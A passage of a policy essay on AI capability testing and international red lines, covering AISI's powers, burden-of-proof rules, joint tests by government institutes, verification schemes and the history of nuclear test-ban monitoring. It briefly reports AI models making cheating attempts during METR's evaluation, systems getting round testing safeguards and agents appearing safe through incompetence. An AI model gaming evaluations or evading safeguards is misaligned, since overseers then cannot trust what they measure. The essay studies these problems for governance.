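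*Safety first?* also described AISI's work as "testing without teeth". At the time, three of the four main developers had not given AISI the early access it had requested, and AISI had no power to block a release, whatever its tests found. Access has since improved. AISI and its American counterpart tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release in late 2024, and AISI has continued to test both companies' models. But access is still voluntary, and AISI's statement of October 2026 does not address the complaint about its powers.

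The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024), which drew on interviews with 16 experts, ranked three possible uses of evaluations from most to least workable at the time: exploring risks to inform policy, investigating a particular model or company, and licensing models before sale. The institute still wanted regulators to have the power to block releases immediately, and expected that power to improve the tests. In medicine, regulators can refuse to approve a drug, so companies have to produce evidence that satisfies them, and the two sides work out together what a trial should measure. Britain chose the opposite order for AI, developing tests before granting the power to block releases. The comparison with medicine is limited because, according to the institute, medicine has a strong theory of why a trial's results should apply to other patients, and AI has no equivalent.

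In a 2026 letter to Britain's AI minister, the Royal Statistical Society (RSS) warned that the country's regulatory framework had developed faster than the evaluation skills and methods needed to support it. The RSS was writing about regulators, while the Ada Lovelace Institute was writing about AISI, which is not a regulator. Britain could well have some regulators that lack good tests, as well as a testing body that has no rules to enforce.

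### Changing who must prove what

Legislators often have to act before the science is settled, and they do so by deciding who has the burden of proof. A government could require itself to show that a model is dangerous before blocking it, or, as the Beijing signatories wanted, require the developer to show that the model is safe. It could also set the legal threshold well below the level at which it thinks the danger begins.

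The earlier example of 1,000 models shows how much the choice matters. Suppose a developer who has to show safety must bring the chance of a crossing down to 5 per cent. For the margin, suppose that with a lower threshold the test catches 95 per cent of the models over the true line but also flags 20 per cent of those under it.

| Rule | Dangerous models released | Harmless models held back | What the government needs |
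|---|---|---|---|
| The state must show danger | 90 of 300 | 35 of 700 | Its own testers, able to draw out nearly all of a model's ability |
| The developer must show safety, using the original test | None | All 700 | Reviewers who can find the holes in a developer's evidence and repeat some of its tests |
| A threshold with a margin | 15 of 300 | 140 of 700 | An agreed routine test, and research on how wide the margin should be |

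The first rule would require the most from government testers. A model that the original test has flagged is 86 per cent likely to be over the line, which would meet the standard of proof in a civil court but probably not in a criminal one, so contested cases would need further testing. Under AISI's 2024 plan, automated tests take one to two weeks including the report, while the most thorough level takes several weeks of expert effort and may include uplift studies, which can need hundreds of volunteers. AISI also said it needs a version of the model without refusals, permission to train it further, and regular technical discussions with the company's own testers. A developer would have strong reasons to refuse all three if the state were trying to ban its product.

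If the burden of proof falls on the developer, its interest is reversed, because it cannot sell the model until it has produced the evidence. Developers usually present this evidence as a safety case, which AISI defines as a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. In November 2024 AISI published a template for one kind, an "inability" argument that a system cannot carry out cyberattacks. The developer must identify the routes to harm, name the ability that each route requires, and show that the model lacks it even when skilled people try hard to draw it out. Like any other test, this last step can reveal an ability but cannot prove its absence. The developer is still better placed than the state to carry it out, since it knows how it trained the model and has the resources to run the 300 attempts.

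Safety cases can also rest on safeguards, and AISI published an example in 2025. A developer could concede that a model is capable of helping with a weapon but argue that safeguards prevent customers from getting that help. As with Claude Fable 5.1, this argument works only if the red line is defined by the help customers receive, not by the model's ability.

Someone would still have to check the developer's argument. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, suggests in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that developers make specific safety claims and that outside evaluators with access like that of employees try to verify or falsify them. Leading companies committed to such access in September 2026. Apollo Research warns that the arrangement may achieve little if evaluators lack resources or if their findings carry little weight in decisions. A developer's right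 to review findings before publication is another risk. OpenAI had that right over METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions, but it told readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. Checking is also expensive. The Ada Lovelace Institute estimated that established safety regulators typically cost more than £100 million a year.

The main objection to a strict duty to prove safety is that developers cannot yet meet it. In the example, a model that passes the test still has a 12 per cent chance of being over the line, so no developer could meet the 5 per cent standard. AISI's view that the science cannot support certification implies the same, because if an expert government body cannot give confident assurances, a company with something to sell will struggle to give credible ones. A strict duty would therefore work as a moratorium. People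 who want to halt the development of more capable AI might welcome that, but they would need to persuade governments to accept a halt openly, since the companies would soon point out the effect.

A margin weakens this objection. In the example, a model that stays below the lower threshold has a 2.6 per cent chance of being over the true line (15 of 575), which meets the 5 per cent standard. The developer can then meet its duty, but the 140 harmless models that land in the margin have to wait for closer testing. A government could begin with the cheap automated test, require a full safety case only from the models it flags, and use its own experts only for the cases it doubts.

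The margin must be wider when the measurement is less certain. Under METR's usual scoring, the top of GPT-5.6 Sol's interval is about 3.5 times the estimate. If the danger began at 40 hours and other models had similar intervals, the legal threshold would have to be about 11 hours. Without the cheating attempts, the top of the interval is about 160 times the estimate, and the threshold would fall to 15 minutes, which would outlaw models that have been on sale for years. The margin must also allow for what users will get out of a model after release with better software and more computing power. Better tests are therefore worth paying for even when the developer bears the burden of proof, because each improvement lets the government narrow the margin and hold back fewer harmless models.

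## Getting rival states to accept the same measurement

If a government finds a model over its threshold and checks the result carefully, it convinces its own ministers. But a rival government has little more reason to believe the finding than it had to believe the developer, because each state wants its own companies to win. The argument for testing first is that governments must be able to measure models because rivals will not trust developers' measurements. An international red line also requires other governments to accept the result or be able to repeat the test.

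### Testing one model in three countries

The most direct attempt at shared measurement is the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a network of government testing bodies set up in November 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, but not China. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) and made Britain its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

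The members have very different resources. Britain's institute got priority use of the national AI computing programme. Kenya's has a permanent team and a multi-year mandate but no publicly documented dedicated computing (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, 2026).

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes each tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a model that anyone can download, on the same public questions. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes this as a trial of the testing process. The testers knew some questions were too easy to reveal much about the model, but the three institutes still got different scores.

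| Institute | School maths, first score | School maths, after debugging | Reading comprehension (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9% | 96.2% | 77.5 |
| Britain | 94.8% | 94.8% | 73.3 |
| United States | 96.4% | 96.4% | 82.7 |

On school maths, the teams shared their code and the model's answers and read through them together. They traced the gap in their scores to how their software picked the final answer out of the model's text and how much room it gave the model for reasoning. After they corrected both, the scores were close.

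Debugging could not close the gap in reading comprehension because no team had made a mistake. The American team told the model to reason step by step and spent extra time improving its instructions, while the other two teams used basic instructions. The American score was 9.4 points above the British one, more than 20 times the margin of error either team reported. If an agreement had banned reading comprehension above a threshold of 80, the model would have been over the limit on the American test and under it on the British and Singaporean tests.

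These were friendly governments with nothing at stake. A state would want to perfect the instructions it gives a rival's model during testing, but would have a reason to leave them basic when testing its own. Sharing code and transcripts solved the problem with the maths test, but sharing them would be much harder for tests of weapons knowledge, because the transcripts of a good test would contain the knowledge that governments want to keep secret.

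### Joint tests of agents

The network ran two more exercises in 2025. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes the first, in which members translated more than 6,000 prompts to find out whether models' safeguards hold in other languages. The second, published in July, tested agents, so it is closer to what a red line on replication would require. In *International Joint Testing Exercise*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) call it the largest the members had run.

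In one half of the July exercise, AISI, the EU's AI Office and Australia's institute gave two openly available models 119 hacking tasks, with ten attempts at each. Rewording the instructions or removing a tool made no significant difference. Raising the "temperature", which makes a model's choices more random, lowered one model's success rate, but Seah and colleagues identify that model as Model E in their analysis and Model F in their list of findings. The choice of tasks mattered most. On the easier set, the testers found signs of a fault in the test environment, such as a missing file, in 13 per cent of Model E's failed attempts and 40 per cent of Model F's. The models could still have solved these tasks another way, but an inspector who didn't read the transcripts would have blamed the failures on the models alone.

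Doubling the limit on how much text an agent could process, from 2.5 to 5 million tokens (words or pieces of words), produced almost no extra successes. Seah and colleagues warned that this might not hold for more capable models, and by mid-2026 AISI found that a higher limit did change its results. If states had written the 2025 limit into a treaty, the official test would have understated new models' abilities within a year or so.

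Singapore led the other half, on fraud and leaks of personal information in nine languages. Two AI models graded the agents' behaviour, and people checked the grades. In Farsi, the AI graders disagreed with the human annotators in 22 and 27 per cent of cases. Canada's team, which handled Farsi, found that the agents seemed harder to hijack in Farsi than in English. The team concluded that the agents were worse at using their tools in Farsi, and expected them to become less safe as their Farsi improved. A system can therefore appear safe in a test because it is incompetent.

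### Who ran the tests

Adan and colleagues recorded what every member did in the three exercises. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Australia ran its own tests in both 2025 exercises, and France, South Korea and the EU's AI Office ran some in the exercise on agents, in which the United States did not take part. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks and their tools, but the lead institute ran them and scored them by its own methods. Neither Kenya nor Canada is recorded as running a model in any of the exercises. Canada is much richer than Kenya, so national wealth does not explain the division of work. The records do not show whether the two countries chose their roles.

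Adan and colleagues count an evaluator as independent only if it can use its own judgement, run and repeat the tests, and keep doing so over time. Of the twelve African evaluation projects they studied, only the two that controlled both the design of their tests and the resources to run them reached a high degree of independence. They acknowledge that this finding is partly a matter of definition, since they count the ability to run tests as part of independence. The distinction still matters for a treaty, because a country that has written some of the questions but cannot run the model has to trust another country's report of the result.

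Treaty parties would waste resources if each built its own AISI. Adan and colleagues suggest that each participant in a joint test should get direct access to the model and lead at least one part of the work. A treaty body could adopt this rule. By November 2026, however, they had found no published joint exercise later than the one from July 2025.

### What the members agreed in Seoul

The network's members met in Seoul in July 2026, just after completing their first guidance on good practice. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) covers defining the purpose of a test, choosing questions, drawing out the model's ability, and running and debugging the software. It is meant mainly for private evaluators who want to use existing tests.

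The guidance addresses the problem that produced the three reading scores. Evaluators should always mark answers in the same way, but they may need to prompt each model differently, because a prompt that suits one model can hide another's ability. States could base a red-line rule on this by agreeing on how to mark a success, letting each party prompt the model as it liked, and counting the highest score that the others could confirm. Rivals would then not need to agree on the best way to test. Testing a rival's model as hard as possible would be useful, because a real success proves an ability no matter who obtains it.

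This rule would suit tests of replication, because a party could repeat a successful run in front of the others. It would suit studies of weapons uplift much less, because nobody can quickly repeat a laboratory trial with 153 people. The guidance covers neither case, since it leaves out tests of agents and studies of human uplift. It also does not discuss how to interpret results. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the members plan to concentrate on agents next.

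Two members published their own advice relevant to red lines. Canada's institute argued that evaluators should be open about their methods but withhold dangerous material, such as test questions about chemical or biological weapons. Other countries could then check how a test worked without being able to run it. France's institute, writing about evaluators with limited resources, recommended first identifying the decision a test will inform and the results that would change that decision. An agreed red line would specify both, which is a reason to agree on the line before perfecting the test.

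### Testing without permission

To repeat a test, a government needs access to the model. Developers of closed models keep them on their own computers, so AISI can test them only if the companies agree, and a foreign government has no stronger claim to access. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, any government can download them and check another government's results.

America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the successor to the US AI Safety Institute, has tested Chinese models, including GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released with open weights on 16 June 2026. Three weeks later, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) described it as probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, with hacking abilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6.

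Britain then joined the testing. Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, released Kimi K3 on 16 July, and a week later the two institutes published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They used ExploitBench, a public set of 41 tasks in which a model tries to turn known flaws in the Chrome browser into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, where an attacker can run any code on the target, while the strongest models reached it on an average of 20 tasks. In a simulated attack on a company's network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models, but it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

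The institutes called the results preliminary. Moonshot did not plan to publish the model's weights until 27 July, and the way it hosted the model meant the institutes could run only some of their tests. They tested the closed American models with the safeguards switched off, which outsiders cannot do without the companies' help. Chinese testers could rerun ExploitBench on Kimi K3, but without that help they could not reproduce the results for the American models.

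No decision depended on the two institutes' finding that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, trailed its American competitors. If they had instead declared that it had crossed a red line, the Chinese government could have replied that a ban would remove a rival to American companies.

Governments can test such models quickly when they want to. In Just Security, a former official who led AI diplomacy at the US State Department recalls that CAISI tested another Chinese model, DeepSeek-R1, within a week of its release. The results then went unpublished for months while Commerce Department leaders hesitated. CAISI could already test the model, so better tests would not have prevented the delay.

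Testing also could not stop the release of Kimi K3. The two institutes found that the model's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting attacks, but neither had authority over Moonshot, and nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded. Open weights therefore make a prohibition hard to enforce, even though they make a measurement easy for rivals to share.

### The European Union's powers

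Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can require the developer to provide access. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also tell a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

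The Commission can do some testing too. Its AI Office was one of the three bodies that ran the hacking tests in the July 2025 exercise, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). But developers of the most powerful models must also evaluate their own products. According to NAAIMES, the EU's code of practice for these developers requires evaluations that others could reproduce and whose results hold outside the laboratory. Companies must therefore produce much of the evidence, which the Commission can check.

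Unlike Britain, the EU can demand access, punish a refusal and act on what its testers find. It also partly solves the problem of distrust, because an American or Chinese developer that wants European customers must accept the Commission's measurements whether or not its own government trusts them. The Beijing scientists similarly proposed that an international audit should decide whose companies could sell into global markets.

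Conditions on market access put little pressure on a developer that doesn't need the market. A company can withhold a model from Europe, and a government's military models are never on sale. Covering such models requires an agreement between governments.

### China and the fear of one-sided restraint

China endorsed the Bletchley Declaration but does not belong to the testing network. Britain and the United States test Chinese models, but not jointly with China.

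In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues describe American lawmakers turning away from strict rules for fear of losing ground to China, and the Chinese government retreating from stricter proposals amid talk that failing to develop AI is the greatest threat to security. Each might accept limits if it knew the other was keeping them. Verification is supposed to provide that knowledge, and capability tests are only one part of verification.

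A test result describes the copy that the testers had. A state could submit a weakened model and use a stronger one, or train the dangerous model somewhere else. Baker and colleagues, most of whom work at RAND, therefore divide verification into four tasks:

- showing that the models a state has declared, and their outputs, came from the work that it described;
- showing that those models have the required properties, for example that they score below a threshold;
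- accounting for everything that the known AI data centres did;
- showing that there are no hidden data centres, or large scattered collections of chips, that could be used for a breach.

The second task requires AISI's kind of expertise, but only if the rule concerns what an AI system can do. If the rule limits training compute, rivals have to accept a count of chips and operations, and the people who make that count need to know about computer hardware and inspection more than about AI evaluation.

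### Six ways of checking

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, three using equipment and three using people. Each layer could in principle be sufficient on its own.

| Layer | What it observes | Main weakness | Does it use capability tests? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Records that the chips keep of their own activity | Unsolved technical problems, and suppliers that the parties may not trust | Yes, if the rule concerns an ability |
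| Network taps | Data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware | Yes, if the rule concerns an ability |
| Sensors in data centres | Power use and similar signs, which inspectors compare with the work a state has declared | Needs separate computers that all parties trust | Yes, if the rule concerns an ability |
| Whistleblower programmes | What staff report | Depends on how many people know of a breach and how loyal they are | No, but staff could report a rigged test |
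| Interviews with staff | Inconsistencies between accounts | People may lie successfully | No, but interviews could expose a rigged test |
| National intelligence | Whatever spies and intercepted messages reveal | Other countries can hardly check it | No, but spies could expose a rigged test |

The equipment mainly establishes which model ran and on what data, so the parties know they are testing the right thing. Baker and colleagues think states could get around the layers that rely on equipment until researchers make substantial progress on them. The layers that rely on people need much less preparation.

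Having several layers helps only if they do not fail together. If, for illustration, each layer had a 50 per cent chance of exposing a breach, six independent layers would expose it 98 per cent of the time (1 − 0.5⁶), and the three that rely on people would do so 88 per cent of the time. But if a state chose only loyal staff for a secret project, those three could all fail for the same reason, and their combined chance would drop towards 50 per cent. The equipment would therefore add most against states that are best at keeping their people quiet.

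Baker and colleagues also limit their scheme to activities that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. That covers the training of frontier models, but not the small open models that the Fudan researchers found could copy themselves, some of which run on a personal computer. Even a perfect scheme would show only that a state had followed the agreed technical rule, and that rule could be ineffective if the parties had set the threshold in the wrong place.

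One suggestion is for an agreement to define refusing to cooperate with inspectors as a breach, so that other states would not have to prove what the refusing state was hiding.

### Whether inspectors can stand in for technology

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, agree that most of the technical methods need years of research, but they are more hopeful about acting soon. They think greater access, such as physical inspection of data centres, can often substitute for immature technology. They wrote the report for MIRI, whose proposed halt to AI development depends on verification being possible.

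To locate AI chips, inspectors could start immediately by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to check that none leave. In future, chips might report their own locations, but anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its reports. Scher and Thiergart would follow chips from the factory rather than search for secret buildings, because few companies make the chips and the supply is easier to watch.

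Inspectors could also limit what the chips are used for. In one design, 128 chips exchange data quickly among themselves but have only a very slow connection to the outside. The connection can carry answers to users but not the much larger amount of data that chips exchange in a big training run. Inspectors would have to see the cables and keep monitoring them, but would not need to see any code.

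Evaluations are a harder case because nobody can tell which model a server is running by looking at it. Scher and Thiergart propose running the tests in a sealed part of a chip that runs only code both sides have approved and hides its contents from both. The parties would check that the model inside is the one the developer trained or deployed, for example by comparing digital fingerprints of the files. Even a small update would change the fingerprint, so the parties would have to repeat the check for each new version. Scher and Thiergart warn that today's chips may not be secure enough against a well-resourced government. Even with secure chips, they add, the science of evaluation is so young that many important properties might remain impossible to verify.

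Physical inspection can therefore make up for a good deal of missing technology when a rule covers chips, but for much less when it covers what AI systems can do. Inspection also depends on political will, as Scher and Thiergart acknowledge. A government that refuses to let foreigners test its models may also refuse to let them inspect its data centres.

### The Call for Control

On 21 September 2026 Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, proposed an institution that could help rival states accept the same measurements. Their statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), warns that some AI systems have got round testing safeguards. According to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026), the statement calls on companies to accept mandatory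 testing before deployment and independent evaluation, and to give qualified evaluators enough access. It asks governments to coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that countries in every region have access to "trusted evaluation". It also asks UN members to explore creating the institution, which could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

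Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries supported the statement at its launch, according to the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). Besides Finland and Norway, Asianet Newsable lists Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Leaders outnumber countries because Finland's president and prime minister both signed, as did Ursula von der Leyen for the European Commission. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that the United States, China, Britain and France were not on the list, which remains open to others. Of the testing network's ten members, only Australia, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and the EU were represented.

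The Call for Control is not binding and contains no thresholds. Its organisers also chose not to ask for a pause in AI development, according to InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026). Stubb told reporters that he would personally prefer a UN body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, but he left the body's form open to avoid putting off governments wary of the UN.

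The measurement problem is easier if crossing a threshold only leads states to meet. If it leads to a ban, a false alarm takes a company's product off the market, so the company and its government will dispute every detail of the test. A false alarm that leads to a meeting takes up a few days of some diplomats' time. Existing tests, though uncertain, may be good enough to trigger a meeting, and states could tighten the consequences as the tests improve.

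The institution would still need to learn that a model had crossed a threshold. It could download open-weight models and test them itself. For closed models, it would depend on the developers or their governments, and the two countries that lead AI development have not signed. Stubb hopes both will join and argues that some safeguards would serve each country's interests.

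## Whether verification came before the ban in arms control

In the mid-1950s the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about banning nuclear tests much as governments now disagree about AI red lines. American officials wanted a working system of controls before signing anything. Soviet officials wanted the ban first, because they thought inspections without a treaty would only help American spies. In April 1958 President Eisenhower proposed a meeting of technical experts and called such studies "the necessary preliminaries to putting political decisions actually into effect". Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, at first refused, saying a test ban was a political matter, not a scientific one.

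Past treaties can show whether governments have to be able to measure something before they ban it. Measurement methods existed before some bans, were developed during the negotiations for others, and arrived after still others were signed. Nuclear testing has the longest record.

### The network nobody built

The experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958. Four Western countries sent a joint team and the Soviet bloc sent four delegations, but Scoville's *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, which the CIA later declassified, calls the meeting in effect a conference between the Soviet Union and the West. The delegates soon agreed that tests in the air and under water were easy to detect from sound waves, radio waves and radioactive debris. But a deeply buried explosion gives off only seismic waves, which earthquakes also produce. The experts had data from just one contained underground test,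 the American RAINIER explosion of September 1957, which released as much energy as 1,700 tons of TNT (1.7 kilotons).

*Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) describes the bargaining that followed. The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 monitoring posts. Two American physicists calculated that identifying 90 per cent of one-kiloton explosions would take about 650. William Penney, who led the British delegation, suggested a compromise of 160 to 170, which he thought would identify 90 per cent of events of five kilotons or more. Inspectors would have to visit the sites of the unidentified events, between 20 and 100 a year. The conference recommended a system based on Penney's plan, so the two sides agreed on how to monitor a ban before they began to negotiate one.

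The agreement on the monitoring network lasted less than five months. In January 1959 the chief American negotiator told his Soviet counterpart that new tests in Nevada put the network's threshold at about 20 kilotons instead of five. An American seismologist then told Congress that between 100 and 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would look just like a five-kiloton explosion. The physicist Albert Latter calculated that setting off a bomb in a large enough underground cavity could weaken its signal as much as 300-fold. The Panel on Seismic Improvement, which the White House had asked to strengthen the network without adding staffed posts, thought a tenfold reduction was more likely. Soviet delegates asked why a country that wanted a treaty was paying people to invent ways of breaking it.

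The dispute narrowed to how many suspicious events foreigners could inspect on Soviet soil each year. The Americans asked for 20, and later for eight to ten. Khrushchev offered two or three. In July 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up on a complete ban and prohibited tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The Limited Test Ban Treaty does not mention verification, because its parties assumed that each could detect such tests with its own instruments.

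The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty is the best single piece of evidence for the claim that measurement comes first, since governments banned the tests they could detect and left out underground tests, which they thought they could not detect. Over the next three decades the nuclear powers carried out more than 1,500 underground explosions, about one a week. The Norwegian seismologist Ringdal (1987) concluded that the treaty had moved tests underground without significantly reducing their number, although fallout dropped sharply.

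But the officials had underestimated their instruments. By the early 1970s it was clear that almost no Soviet or Chinese earthquakes could be mistaken for a five-kiloton explosion. Seismologists had found that an earthquake's surface waves, which travel along the ground, are on average more than six times as large as those of an explosion with the same signal through the deep Earth. The seismologists published the key results in 1963 and later, too late for the negotiators. Richards and Zavales conclude that by the late 1960s monitoring had reached the standard that the United States demanded in 1963. They add that if governments had built the 1958 network, it would have detected signals about ten times smaller than that standard required.

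The failed talks led to the funding for much of this progress. Before 1960, pure seismology in the United States received about $0.7 million a year in national funding. The Panel on Seismic Improvement recommended about $18 million a year, and the government spent it, partly on a worldwide network of some 125 standard stations. Seismologists could then use those stations to practise on years of underground explosions that a complete ban would have prevented.

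Better seismology might not have produced a complete ban on nuclear tests in 1963. Richards and Zavales think Congress would not have supported one even if Kennedy and Khrushchev had agreed on the number of inspections. They also point out that scientists could estimate what a network would detect, but whether that detection was good enough was a political question that governments kept asking the scientists to answer.

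### One explosion, two yields

The next treaty had a numerical threshold, like many proposed AI red lines. In July 1974 President Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground tests to 150 kilotons from 1976. The number came from political bargaining rather than from seismologists. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) reports that the American arms control agency recommended 75 kilotons and Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow. Henry Kissinger raised it to 150 after learning overnight that the defence secretary would accept nothing lower. Stations outside the testing country could have monitored any of these three limits.

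Checking the limit took two steps. Seismologists measured an explosion's magnitude, *m*, from the waves that reached distant stations, then converted it into a yield, *Y*, in kilotons, with a formula fitted to explosions of known size. The Americans had such explosions mainly in Nevada, where the hot rock deep below the test site absorbs seismic waves. The rock under the main Soviet site, in East Kazakhstan, absorbs much less, so the same bomb produces a larger signal there. Richards and Zavales give a published formula for each place, using logarithms to base 10:

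- Nevada: m = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y
- East Kazakhstan: m = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y

If the Soviet Union set off a test of exactly 150 kilotons, the legal maximum, its magnitude would be 4.45 + 0.75 log 150 = 6.082. An analyst using the Nevada formula would then calculate log Y = (6.082 − 3.92) / 0.81 = 2.669, which gives a yield of about 467 kilotons, so a lawful test would appear to be about three times the limit. *Yields of underground nuclear explosions at Azgir and Shagan River, USSR* gives a slightly different formula for part of the Soviet site, m = 4.48 + 0.79 log Y, which would make the same test appear to be about 650 kilotons.

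American officials had reason to expect this. In 1965 the United States exploded 80 kilotons on an Alaskan island, and the Nevada formula gave 300. Yet in 1976 the air force's monitoring centre began reporting Soviet tests well above 150 kilotons, and President Carter's officials protested privately to Moscow. In 1977 the centre's scientific reviewers agreed that the estimates needed a correction. They chose one about half the size that the data suggested, so as not to underestimate a Soviet test. The government kept its exact formula secret, but the published ones show what half a correction does:

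| Correction for the difference in rock | Magnitude after correction | Yield by the Nevada formula |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.08 | 467 kilotons |
| Half | 5.88 | 265 kilotons |
| Full | 5.68 | 150 kilotons |

From 1981 to 1990 American administrations repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty*, published by the conservative Heritage Foundation, argued that Carter had introduced the correction to yield estimates to avoid a confrontation. It noted that analysts could compare tests at one site very accurately, and that most of the suspicious tests came from a single area. Both points are true but prove little, because an error in converting seismic magnitude to yield inflates the estimate for every test at a site in the same proportion. Evernden and Marsh (1987) traced the difference between the sites to variations in the Earth's crust and upper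 mantle.

Officials also misread the random error. They described seismic estimates as accurate to a factor of two, meaning that 95 per cent of readings of a 150-kiloton explosion would fall between 75 and 300. Defence witnesses therefore told Congress that a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons might have been 300. But a 300-kiloton test had less than 1 chance in 40 of reading as 150 or below, and the same chance of reading as more than 600, so a cheat could not count on the error to hide a test that large. Combining independent methods would also have reduced the random error. With Z methods, each accurate to a factor of two, the combined factor is 2^(1/√Z), or about 1.6 for two methods and 1.5 for three. Combining methods could not remove the error from the rock, which skewed estimates in the same direction every time, and to correct it the Americans needed a Soviet explosion whose size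 they knew.

In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union each watched a nuclear explosion at the other's test site (Priestley, Walter and colleagues, 1990, *Regional seismic recordings of the Soviet nuclear explosion*). The American method, called CORRTEX, used an electrical cable in a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable, and the Americans calculated the yield from the speed of the crushing. Seismologists also recorded the Soviet explosion. Priestley and colleagues calculated a yield of 118 kilotons, using waves that travel through the crust and avoid the deeper rock that had complicated earlier estimates. Two other seismic studies estimated 113 to 117 and 115 to 122 kilotons.

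The American test that summer was more awkward because CORRTEX reportedly measured 155 to 163 kilotons, over the legal limit, while the Soviet news agency said distant Soviet seismometers had measured 140. The State Department announced that the test complied with the treaty. It probably did, because CORRTEX had an error of about 30 per cent, but American officials had not given Soviet tests the same benefit of the doubt.

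During the experiment the two governments also exchanged data they had held back for 12 years, including the yields of five earlier Soviet tests. In its February 1990 report on Soviet compliance, the American government stopped calling violations "likely" and wrote instead that "past evidence suggested" some tests had been too large. The Senate approved the treaty unanimously that September, after both countries had observed it for 14 years.

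Van der Vink and Paine believe that the technical dispute was largely a cover for the Reagan administration's opposition to a complete test ban. CORRTEX could not have verified such a ban, because a government has to know about a test in advance to put a cable beside it. Soon after leaving the administration, a senior defence official wrote that some colleagues considered this limitation a virtue, because time spent on the method put off a complete ban. Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, which campaigned for a complete ban, so their account is not neutral. Still, it fits the government's behaviour. In 1987 the White House rejected a proposal for 12 American seismic stations in the Soviet Union while complaining that it lacked Soviet data. Paine's organisation had already put three stations around the Soviet test site in 1986, by agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences.

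### Britain's seismologists at Blacknest

One estimate of the 1988 Soviet explosion came partly from Blacknest, a country house in Berkshire. Britain had based a team of seismologists there after the Geneva conference to work out how to monitor a test ban. The team, which checked other countries' bombs, was part of the government establishment that made Britain's nuclear weapons.

Britain could collect seismic data on Soviet nuclear tests without Soviet permission. *Yield determination of Soviet underground nuclear explosions* (Ringdal and Marshall, 1989) describes four British arrays, each with 19 or 20 linked seismometers, that had been running in Scotland, Canada, India and Australia since the mid-1960s. Ringdal and Marshall studied 96 presumed explosions in one part of the Soviet site, using magnitudes calculated at Blacknest.

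To turn these into yields, Ringdal and Marshall still needed one explosion of known yield, which they found in Soviet engineering papers. In January 1965 the Soviet Union had used a nuclear explosion to dig a reservoir. The engineers reported a crater 204 metres in radius and a rule that the radius in metres is 51 times Y^(1/3.4), where Y is the yield in kilotons. Since 204 is four times 51, the yield was 4^3.4, or about 111 kilotons. Ringdal and Marshall used this to set their scale and estimated the yield of the 1988 explosion at 113 to 117 kilotons. They acknowledged that if the 1965 figure was 10 per cent too low, so were all the others.

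Blacknest was therefore built with a treaty in mind, and it gave Britain a working capacity to measure nuclear explosions. Britain still tested its own weapons in Nevada until 1991, almost 30 years after the arrays opened. The Soviet Union had a similar capacity. According to *Teleseismic Monitoring of Underground Nuclear Explosions at the Nevada Test Site*, its station at Borovoye in Kazakhstan began continuously observing the American test site in 1960, from 10,000 kilometres away.

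### Rehearsing a ban for 20 years

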